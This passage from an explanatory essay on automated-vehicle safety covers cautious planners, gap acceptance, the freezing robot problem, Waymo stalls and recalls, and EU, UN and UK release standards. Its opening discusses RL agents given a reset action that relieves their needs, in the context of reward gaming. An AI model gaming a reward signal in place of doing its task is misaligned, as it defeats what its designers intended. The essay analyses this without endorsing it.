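Metoyer then gave the agents an extra action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 training runs learned the task with this action available, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs learned with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

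The agents could have earned more reward by doing the task than by ignoring it. On each of 200 sampled layouts of the main task, an agent could have earned at least 1.46, after the usual discount for later rewards, by using the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents averaged about 0.7, nearly all of it from relieving their needs. Their behaviour remained close to random, and in some settings they used the reset less often than would be expected by chance. Metoyer therefore describes the result mainly as a failure to learn the task rather than as agents learning to cheat.

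In one setting, the agent learned the task in 11 of 20 runs when rewarded for the goal alone. Adding the needs raised this to 20, but adding the reset action as well cut it to 1. A penalty of 0.01 points per reset raised the number to only 3, while a penalty of 0.1 restored it to 20.

CaRL's 100 points are also a fixed maximum, but a car can earn them only by covering its route. A closer parallel would be a car that earned points for bringing its estimated risk back below a threshold and could reset the estimate by recalibrating a sensor. Capping those points wouldn't ensure that it learned to drive safely. The designer would also have to prevent the policy from triggering the reset or penalise resets heavily enough to discourage them.

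## When other road users respond to the threshold

A car that waits for a very large gap before pulling out is safer during that manoeuvre, whether an engineer chose the gap or the car learned it in training. But the cars behind it have to wait, and other people may change their behaviour once they know how the car will act.

### Waiting for a gap

Suppose a car on a side road has to cross a main road, where vehicles pass at random at an average rate of q per second. The car sets off as soon as the next τ seconds are clear. The chance that a particular gap is long enough is e^(−qτ), so the car lets an average of e^(qτ) − 1 gaps go by. Those rejected gaps last 1/q − τ/(e^(qτ) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying the number of gaps by their length gives the mean wait:

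(e^(qτ) − 1 − qτ) / q

The last column below assumes that every car on the side road needs its own clear period of τ seconds.

| Required gap | Mean wait at 900 vehicles an hour | Mean wait at 1,800 vehicles an hour | Cars that can leave the side road per hour, at 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 8 s | 32 s | 260 |
| 8 s | 18 s | 99 s | 140 |
| 10 s | 35 s | 285 s | 80 |

At 900 vehicles an hour, raising the required gap from 6 to 10 seconds delays a single car by about 27 seconds, which its passengers might hardly notice. But if 100 cars an hour use the side road and all require 10 seconds, only 80 an hour can leave and the queue keeps growing.

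Real traffic often comes in bunches with longer gaps between them, and drivers on the main road sometimes slow down to let someone in. The formula accounts for neither. A planner that also ignores other people's willingness to make room can get stuck even when a way through exists.

### The freezing robot

Trautman and Krause (2010) named the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a robot's surroundings become complicated enough, its planner finds every path forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive moves.

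One cause is that predictions become less certain the further ahead they look. Suppose two people are walking 4 metres apart, and the planner allows for each of them drifting sideways at up to half a metre per second. Three seconds ahead, only 1 metre of the space between them still counts as clear. More accurate predictions would keep more of that space clear, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's path exactly. If people are walking towards it shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no room, even though they would move apart to let it through.

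Trautman's solution is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The planner starts with the probability of each person's path taken separately. For every pair at every moment, it then multiplies by

1 − α × e^(−d / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the size of the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets its strength. The factor is small when two paths come close together, so the planner treats near-collisions as unlikely. It picks the most probable combination of paths, takes the first step and calculates again. These invented numbers show the effect:

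| Combination of paths | Separate probability | Spacing factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes straight on | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| The people part and the robot goes between them | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| The people go straight on and the robot goes round | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The robot goes between the people. If its planner had assumed they would keep going straight, the robot could only have gone around them, or stopped if there was no room.

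*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports a test of the method in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, a robot completed 488 runs of 6 metres through the crowd. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative planner. At crowd densities close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. Excessive caution can cause collisions as well as delay. In one run described in Trautman's thesis, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

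The experiment favoured cooperation in some ways. Signs warned people about the robot, an operator walked within a few metres of it, and the team gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face to help people notice it. A car that relies on a pedestrian to step aside can do far more harm than the robot if the pedestrian hasn't seen it.

Predicting everyone together also takes a lot of computation. According to Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, the number of samples needed to cover the possibilities grows in proportion to 2^(2nT), for n people and T steps ahead. With five people and ten steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so practical planners have to approximate.

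*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that predicts where pedestrians are going, marks out the zone where the robot could freeze or get in their way, and steers round it, with a limit on how far the robot may deviate. Nobody has to make room for the robot, but it needs space to go round the zone, which a car in a narrow street often lacks.

### Playing chicken at a crossing

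People can also take advantage of a car's caution. Suppose a pedestrian and a car reach an unsignalled crossing at the same time. Each cell in the table gives an invented payoff for the pedestrian, then one for the car.

| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 1, 0 | −100, −10 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

This is a version of the game of chicken. It has two Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the pedestrian waits and the car goes.

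If the car fails to yield with probability p, crossing has an average payoff of

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

Waiting has a payoff of 0, so the pedestrian should cross only if p is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. If a human driver might be distracted, p can easily exceed that. If the pedestrian knows that an automated car will always yield, p is 0 and crossing is the best reply.

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) used game theory to argue that pedestrians will be able to "behave with impunity" because automated cars will avoid risk. He regards this as partly good, since it could shift cities towards neighbourhoods designed for walking. But in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he also imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

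Suppose 450 people an hour step out in front of a car that needs 10 clear seconds to pass. The gap formula gives a mean wait of about 10 seconds. If another 450 people an hour who used to wait for cars now step out as well, the mean wait rises to about 35 seconds.

The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, as The Drive noted in its coverage of the work. Suppose human drivers fail to yield 5 per cent of the time, automated cars always yield, and the two look alike. With the payoffs above, crossing in front of an unknown car becomes worthwhile only when about 80 per cent of cars are automated. A robotaxi with a spinning sensor on its roof is easier to recognise, so people could start to exploit it much sooner.

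Millard-Ball's result comes from a model. A good field test would compare how often people step out in front of recognisable robotaxis and human-driven cars at the same crossing, and check whether the difference grows as residents get used to the robotaxis. Reports of robotaxis stuck in crowds are weaker evidence than such a test would provide, because a planner can freeze among people who aren't trying to exploit it.

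### Do satisficing equilibria help?

*Satisficing Equilibria* (Stirling, Goodrich and Packard, 2002) extends the benefit-and-cost rule from the earlier braking research to several decision makers, whereas game theory usually assumes that each player picks the best reply to the others. A satisficing equilibrium is an option that meets this rule (benefit ≥ b × cost) and is undominated. Groups can apply this test to a combination of everyone's actions, and individuals to their own.

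A Nash equilibrium depends on what each player would gain by switching, whereas a satisficing equilibrium depends on whether an option's benefits justify its drawbacks, which can include harm to others. Stirling and colleagues illustrate the difference with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two suspects each choose to confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, each suspect does better by confessing, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would be better off if both stayed silent.

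In the satisficing version, V measures how willing the pair are to risk a long sentence for a better joint result, and D measures how far they prefer to go their separate ways. With b set at 1, the scores are:

| Joint choice | Benefit | Cost | Acceptable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | V | D | V ≥ D |
| Both confess | 1 − V | V | V ≤ 0.5 |

Only silence is acceptable if V is 0.6 and D is 0.2, and only confessing, as in the Nash equilibrium, is acceptable if V is 0.1 and D is 0.7. Stirling and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people fairly often cooperate even in a single round. A game theorist can reply that suspects who care about each other have different payoffs and so are playing a different game.

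The theory explains how two careful parties can get stuck at the pedestrian crossing. In these invented scores, benefit measures only progress, and cost measures danger and delay. Each column adds up to 1, as the theory requires.

| Joint choice | Benefit | Cost | Acceptable at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses, car yields | 0.35 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Pedestrian waits, car goes | 0.35 | 0.10 | Yes |
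| Both wait | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| Both go | 0.25 | 0.65 | No |

Each party judges an action by adding up the rows in which they take it. Going has a benefit of 0.60 and a cost of 0.75, so it fails. Waiting has a benefit of 0.40 and a cost of 0.25, so it passes. So the pedestrian and the car both wait, which is unacceptable for them as a pair.

Stirling and colleagues suggest lowering b until some joint choice is acceptable to the group and to each member, and they treat the size of the reduction as a measure of the compromise. Here b has to fall to 0.8. At that value, going passes the individual test and the two sensible joint choices become available. But if the pedestrian and the car still decide separately, both may now go, so they need a signal, a right-of-way rule or some other way to settle who goes first.

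The theory is therefore more useful to a designer for diagnosis than for control. It shows why relaxing each car's threshold isn't enough, but it doesn't determine which of the two acceptable outcomes to choose. It also requires joint scores for benefit and cost, which cars from one company could share but a car and a pedestrian can't. Stirling and colleagues present it as an additional tool, not a replacement for game theory.

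### Stopping as the fallback

When no option passes its tests, an automated car usually stops. Engineers call the stable state it should reach a "minimal risk condition". For one car on a quiet street, stopping and asking a remote worker for advice is often reasonable. On 20 December 2025, many cars in San Francisco needed to do this at once.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

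Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it's safe to go. In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

A backlog of requests for remote help can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 30 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If a power cut raises the number to 60 a minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten. The cars are still following the same rule for when to ask for help, but that rule was acceptable only because they rarely needed help at the same time.

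Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. After the power cut, it began giving its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". At a city hearing in March 2026, it described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

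Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" in comments reported by Fortune (2025). He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars began having trouble. This would have reduced new requests, though the cars already on the road would still have needed somewhere to go.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to treating any stop as good enough. He wants the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He reasons that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3, where systems still rely on a person to take over, rather than level 4, where they should handle such problems alone. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so staff may have to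 free them in a particular order. He speculates that some cars may have rejected remote workers' suggestions as unsafe.

Remote help can also fail in the same emergency that makes a car need it. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the power cut affected mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A car that can't reach a remote worker needs an acceptable way to clear the road by itself. US senator Edward Markey (2026) found that companies' policies on remote workers, and the qualifications they require, vary widely.

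Waymo's cars got stuck again on 4 July 2026. For hours, more than 30 blocked the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks, and others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, said that the first car in a line doesn't know what to do and "the rest turn into paperweights". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup matches.

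Four days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, wrote to developers about driverless cars repeatedly interfering with emergency crews. Its letter describes cars that blocked ambulances and others that drove straight into emergency scenes (NHTSA, 2026). The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and asked companies to make fixing the problem a priority. Texas has brought in rules that require licences and emergency response plans (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A San Francisco supervisor has proposed fines, which would give companies a financial reason to take into account the harm from a badly placed stop (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

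A planner could account directly for a stopped car's effect on other road users by ranking places to stop, much as it can rank traffic rules. A parking space would come first, then the kerb, then a lane away from any junction. The car would stop in a junction or in front of a fire station only to avoid an immediate collision. It would also need to keep looking for a better place after stopping, because a car that obstructs no one at first may later be in the way of an ambulance.

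### How assertive should the car be?

The case for more assertive driving is that hesitation also harms people. It delays everyone queued behind the car, can hold up an ambulance and makes the car harder to predict. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reports evidence that hesitant cars and unexpected manoeuvres create risk, and raises concerns about congestion.

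The people who save time from shorter gaps may not be the ones who face the danger. Suppose that accepting a 6-second gap instead of a 10-second one saves 27 seconds but raises the risk of a collision from 0.1 to 0.5 per million crossings. There would then be one extra collision for every 2.5 million crossings, which together would save a little over two years of waiting. Passengers and the drivers queuing behind get that time, while an oncoming driver who gains nothing bears part of the risk. A limit on the risk to each person would stop the planner from accepting a serious danger to someone else in exchange for many small time savings.

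Deterring pedestrians is harder to defend. In the crossing game, waiting is the better choice for a pedestrian only if the car fails to yield in more than 1 per cent of encounters. A car that actually did this would sometimes hit people who crossed anyway, while pedestrians could learn to ignore a threat that was never carried out.

Edging forward while the car can still stop is a safer way to drive assertively. With a half-second response time and braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 0.6 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, but 5.6 metres from 5 metres per second. Creeping forward shows that the car is trying to go, and gives others a chance to make room without relying on them to do so. Creeping can still intimidate someone who walks slowly or can't see the car, so the planner should stop the car when a person hesitates in front of it.

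Waymo's recalls show the danger of going ahead too readily. In December 2025, it recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus but set off again while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Another recall covered cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise them or because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards.

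The problem with closed lanes continued. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Around the same time, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California barred the company's cars from its motorways, and Waymo then stopped using motorways across the country while it worked on a fix. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

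The other November recall dealt with officers directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software by 6 November. A car that loses sight of an officer before the junction can wait, but one that stops halfway across may be in the path of the traffic the officer has just released.

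These failures don't mean that cars should stop more often everywhere, any more than the power cut in December 2025 means that they should accept smaller gaps. The main problems during the power cut were that the cars needed confirmation, waited too long for it and stopped in the way. Waymo could address all three with better information, more remote staff and better stopping places, without accepting a higher risk of hitting anyone.

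## How safe a vehicle must be before release

Regulators who decide whether an automated vehicle may carry the public ask for acceptable safety, because a vehicle that moves at a useful speed can't rule out every collision. The approval rules for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) show where the limit lies when another vehicle cuts in. The automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

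v/2β + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the car's braking (6 metres per second squared), ρ is the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking (0.3 seconds). At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the formula gives 1.64 seconds. If a driver cuts in with 1.2 seconds left, the law does not require the car to avoid hitting them.

If release is delayed until a vehicle is perfect, people will go on dying in the meantime in crashes that human drivers cause. Regulators therefore compare automated vehicles with human drivers instead of with a standard of zero crashes.

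Regulators do require cars to avoid all collisions where this causes little inconvenience. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour. These cars must avoid all collisions with anything that crosses or enters their path in the direction of driving. With the braking figures above, a car needs about 8 metres to stop from 30 kilometres per hour but only 1.3 metres from 10, so it can meet the rule by driving very slowly past blind corners, which would not be acceptable on a main road.

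A release standard is a satisficing rule, but the European rules push it upwards by requiring manufacturers to consider the state of the art when they set their acceptance criteria. A system that was good enough in 2022 may therefore fall short once better ones exist. Simon similarly expected aspiration levels to rise when good options become easy to find.

### The United Nations standard

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules voted for UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both rest on the principle that an automated driving system must not create an unreasonable risk to safety and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes this principle from the January draft.

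The two texts share their technical content but differ in legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, which are likely to include Japan, South Korea and European Union members. These countries recognise each other's approvals. No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. The American regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each signatory is expected to start bringing some or all of such a template into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't.

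Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of governments object.

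Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods are credible, submit a safety case and monitor their vehicles after release. In March 2026 Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely on safety management, the safety case and monitoring more than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls the safety case the "center of gravity" of No. 26. The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the residual risk is not unreasonable.

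One reason to avoid fixed criteria is that they can favour the more dangerous outcome. Under the European rules, a car that can't avoid a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction must cut its speed by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. A car that slows from 60 to 40 before hitting the pedestrian therefore passes, while one that slows from 25 to 8 fails, although its impact carries a twenty-fifth of the energy. Developers can also tune a vehicle to a known test without making it safer elsewhere, and no list of tests covers everything a car will meet.

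The drawback of a safety case is that it relies on judgement. The company chooses the claims and gathers the evidence, and an official decides whether the argument holds. Two officials could reasonably disagree about the same vehicle, but not about whether it slowed by 20 kilometres per hour. Monitoring can correct a bad decision, but only after the public has been exposed to the vehicle. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". GlobalAutoRegs lists at least two further rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

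### The European Union's number

Under the European rules, risk is "unreasonable" if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Each manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria. A suggested criterion, given in a footnote, is 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours.

At 30 miles per hour, a vehicle takes about 3.33 million hours to cover 100 million miles, so the suggested limit comes to 0.33 deaths over that distance. American roads averaged 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024, about 3.6 times as many. The comparison is rough because the American figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, and an hourly limit becomes stricter per mile as speed rises. The suggested limit allows 0.67 deaths per 100 million miles at 15 miles per hour and 0.17 at 60.

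The limit still permits deaths. The European Union's scheme for small production runs allows up to 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type each year. If 1,500 vehicles each ran for ten hours a day, they would operate for about 5.5 million hours a year. At the maximum permitted death rate, this fleet would kill someone about once every two years.

The number is also optional. Under the footnote, manufacturers "could" consider it, but they may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The March 2026 amendment left this unchanged. When an authority approves a vehicle, it accepts the residual risk for entry into service, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the system's lifetime.

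In its comments on the draft, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, asked for a higher standard, based on recent accidents in the area where the vehicle will operate and set above the level of safety already achieved there. Suppose a country averages 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, but the city streets where a robotaxi operates average 0.6. A robotaxi with a rate of 0.9 would be 25 per cent below the national average but 50 per cent above the average for those streets.

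### Britain's two tests

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to authorise vehicles and then assess them every year. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the Act gives the statement two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with them than without them.

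A vehicle can meet either aim and miss the other. These invented figures give injuries per 100 million passenger miles:

| Way of travelling | Injuries |
|---|---|
| Car with a careful human driver | 30 |
| Automated car | 20 |
| Bus | 5 |

If automated cars replace 100 million miles of travel, half by careful drivers and half by bus, injuries rise from 17.5 to 20, even though the automated cars are safer than the careful drivers they are judged against. An automated car with 35 injuries over the same distance would fail that comparison, but could still improve road safety if it mostly replaced trips by drunk or exhausted drivers.

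The government published a draft of the statement in *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026) on 17 June. Its ten principles begin with following traffic law and the Highway Code. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the principles draw on five kinds of careful and competent behaviour: controlling the vehicle, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users and adapting to road conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the principles remain a proposal until the government issues a final version.

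The accompanying press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026), promises "a higher standard than the average human driver". This differs from the standard of a careful and competent driver, though it is easier to picture.

### Which human driver?

Drunk drivers are involved in roughly 30 per cent of American road deaths. If they drive 1 per cent of the miles, the rate for everyone else is about

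1.19 × 0.70 / 0.99 = 0.84 deaths per 100 million miles

An automated vehicle with a rate of 0.95 would be 20 per cent safer than the average driver but 13 per cent more dangerous than the average sober driver. Expert drivers who never speed or look at a phone would presumably have an even lower rate, but no government keeps separate crash statistics for them.

British law already uses the careful and competent driver as a benchmark for human drivers, as the government's research summary *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. A court applies it to one piece of driving after the event, with witnesses and a known outcome, whereas a regulator has to apply it in advance to millions of journeys. Careful drivers sometimes crash without being at fault, so a vehicle could match their crash rate while making mistakes that no careful driver would make.

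Proposed UN guidance lets manufacturers choose the reference driver for their vehicles. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and requires manufacturers to explain how they apply it. They may compare the vehicle with a reference driver, check it against the behaviour expected of one, or do both. The guidance does not presume that any of these approaches is better. A manufacturer could therefore choose a reference driver that its vehicle already outperforms, and the assessor would have to detect this.

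Small differences between reference drivers can reverse a verdict. At a closing speed of 60 kilometres per hour, the European cut-in formula gives these results for drivers who brake equally hard but take different times to react:

| Delay before braking | Time needed to avoid the collision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s, assumed for the automated car | 1.64 s |
| 0.75 s | 2.29 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.04 s |

If a vehicle cuts in with 2.5 seconds left before a collision, the driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond avoids it, but the one who takes 1.5 seconds doesn't. An automated car that crashed would therefore fail if the standard were the quicker driver, but not if it were the slower one. The same European regulation uses the 1.5-second delay elsewhere for drivers who have right of way, so the figure isn't extreme.

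UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, contains two computer models of a competent and careful driver. Testers can use them to decide whether a person could have prevented a crash. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Pierluigi Olleja, Gustav Markkula and Jonas Bärgman tested the models by simulating 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in, with each model replacing the human driver.

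One model generally braked later than the human drivers had and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The other braked much earlier than the drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the late-braking model isn't as competent and careful as it is meant to be, and that the other seems overly careful. If the late-braking model were the benchmark, an automated car could be excused for a crash that an ordinary driver had avoided.

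The sample makes the human drivers look somewhat better than they are, because it includes only events that ended without a crash and so leaves out people who reacted too late in similar situations. But a model of a careful driver should at least avoid the crashes that ordinary drivers avoided.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a stopped SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. An impact at 6 miles per hour carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14, so if the model is right, the car's faster reaction may have spared the child a serious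 injury.

NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. Critics argued that a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared.

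The car reportedly braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit the child. The same braking over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, here 17² − 6² = 253, so a car that started braking at just under 16 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching the child. If the car and Waymo's modelled human both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the human reacts about 0.3 seconds later and would have stopped in time from about 12 miles per hour. These figures are rough, and a slower car would have reached the spot at a different moment, but they suggest that a person with slower reactions could have avoided the collision by driving at a slightly lower speed.

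Waymo's comparison tests competence, meaning how well the car reacted to the situation compared with a human driver. It doesn't test care, which includes choosing how fast to drive past a school with children and double-parked cars around. A defender of Waymo could argue that the car may well have been safer than the traffic it replaced, since many human drivers go faster than 17 miles per hour on such streets. That would only satisfy a standard based on the average driver, and the United Nations and Britain have chosen a different one.

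### Release early or wait?

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation argued for a low threshold. They modelled the effect on American road deaths of releasing automated vehicles to consumers once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, rather than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They varied conditions such as how quickly people adopted the vehicles and how quickly the vehicles improved. Early release saved more lives in the short term under nearly all the conditions they explored, and in the long term under all of them. In some cases the difference was more than half a million lives.

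A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how such a result arises. Suppose human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, and automated vehicles take over a tenth of all driving as soon as they are released. Vehicles that are 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, and vehicles that are 75 per cent safer would save 3,000. If developers need five years to get from one level to the other, with or without early release, releasing early saves 2,000 lives over those years. If they improve only half as fast without public driving, waiting for the safer vehicles takes ten years, and early release saves another 15,000 lives in the second five. Most of the benefit then comes from the faster improvement that public driving allows, rather than from the slightly safer driving at the start.

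The argument can fail on the same figures. If a bad crash soon after an early release led the public to reject the technology, and this delayed the better vehicles by a year, the delay would lead to 3,000 additional deaths, more than the 2,000 that the early driving would prevent.

The model assumed that consumers would use the vehicles from around 2020, but growth has been far slower, and early release has not yet reached the scale on which its largest benefits depend. Waymo's 200 million miles are about 0.006 per cent of what Americans drive in a year. At the average death rate for human drivers, two or three people would have died over that distance, so a 10 per cent improvement would have saved about a quarter of a life.

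The assumption that a whole fleet can learn from one vehicle's mistakes has proved more accurate. Waymo changed its software across the fleet after the San Francisco power cut and after its recalls. But much of the learning no longer requires public release. A driving policy can train on more than a billion simulated kilometres in days through self-play, and companies can test on public roads with a supervisor in the car. Waiting to remove the supervisor slows improvement less than advocates of early release assume, although the power cut exposed a weakness that only a large driverless fleet could have.

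Public tolerance of robotaxis proved fragile after a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise's failure didn't end the industry, since Waymo kept operating throughout, but Cruise lost its chance to improve through driving, the step on which the case for early release most depends.

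In published comparisons, Waymo's crash rates are far more than 10 per cent below the human benchmarks, so its record does not show what happens when a company releases vehicles that are only 10 per cent safer than people.

### What the public asks for

Many people want a far higher threshold than Kalra and Groves did. Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* Each respondent said whether they would accept a given level of traffic risk, either from human-driven vehicles or from self-driving ones. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of people accepted for each kind of vehicle. To be tolerable, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

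Applied to the American average for the sake of comparison, the proposed standards look like this:

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| American average in 2024 | 1.19 |
| Kalra and Groves, early release | 1.07 |
| American average without drunk drivers (estimate above) | 0.84 |
| European Union's indicative figure, at 30 mph | 0.33 |
| Kalra and Groves, late release | 0.30 or 0.12 |
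| Liu and colleagues, tolerable | 0.24–0.30 |
| Liu and colleagues, hoped for by half | 0.01 |

A vehicle that is four times as safe causes 75 per cent fewer deaths, so the minimum safety the public will tolerate matches the stricter policy that Kalra and Groves advised against. Their early-release vehicle would also be about 27 per cent more dangerous than the average sober driver, so it would fail any standard based on careful drivers.

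In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), which reports three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan point to two reasons for such demands: distrust of algorithms and people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they crash half as often as the average driver will see a car that is 25 per cent safer than average as 50 per cent more dangerous than their own driving. Most people can't be much safer than most other people, so a threshold based on these beliefs would be stricter than the facts justify.

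Demands for extra safety can be reasonable. Some drivers are safer than average and would face more risk in a car that only just beats the average. People may also reasonably demand more safety when they can't control the risk, or when one software fault can affect thousands of cars on the same day. Pedestrians don't choose the risk at all. And if the public will shut down a technology after one bad crash, a regulator who wants to save lives has to take that into account, even if the reaction is unreasonable.

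Survey answers may also overstate how much safety people insist on in practice. Passengers already pay for robotaxi rides without proof of a hundredfold improvement. But these passengers chose to ride, and their willingness is little evidence of the views of cyclists and pedestrians who share the road with the cars.

### Who bears the risk

Philip Koopman objects to using any single average, however strict, because a vehicle can lower the total number of deaths while raising the risk for some groups. Suppose deaths per 100 million miles change as follows:

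| Group | Human drivers | Automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.8 |

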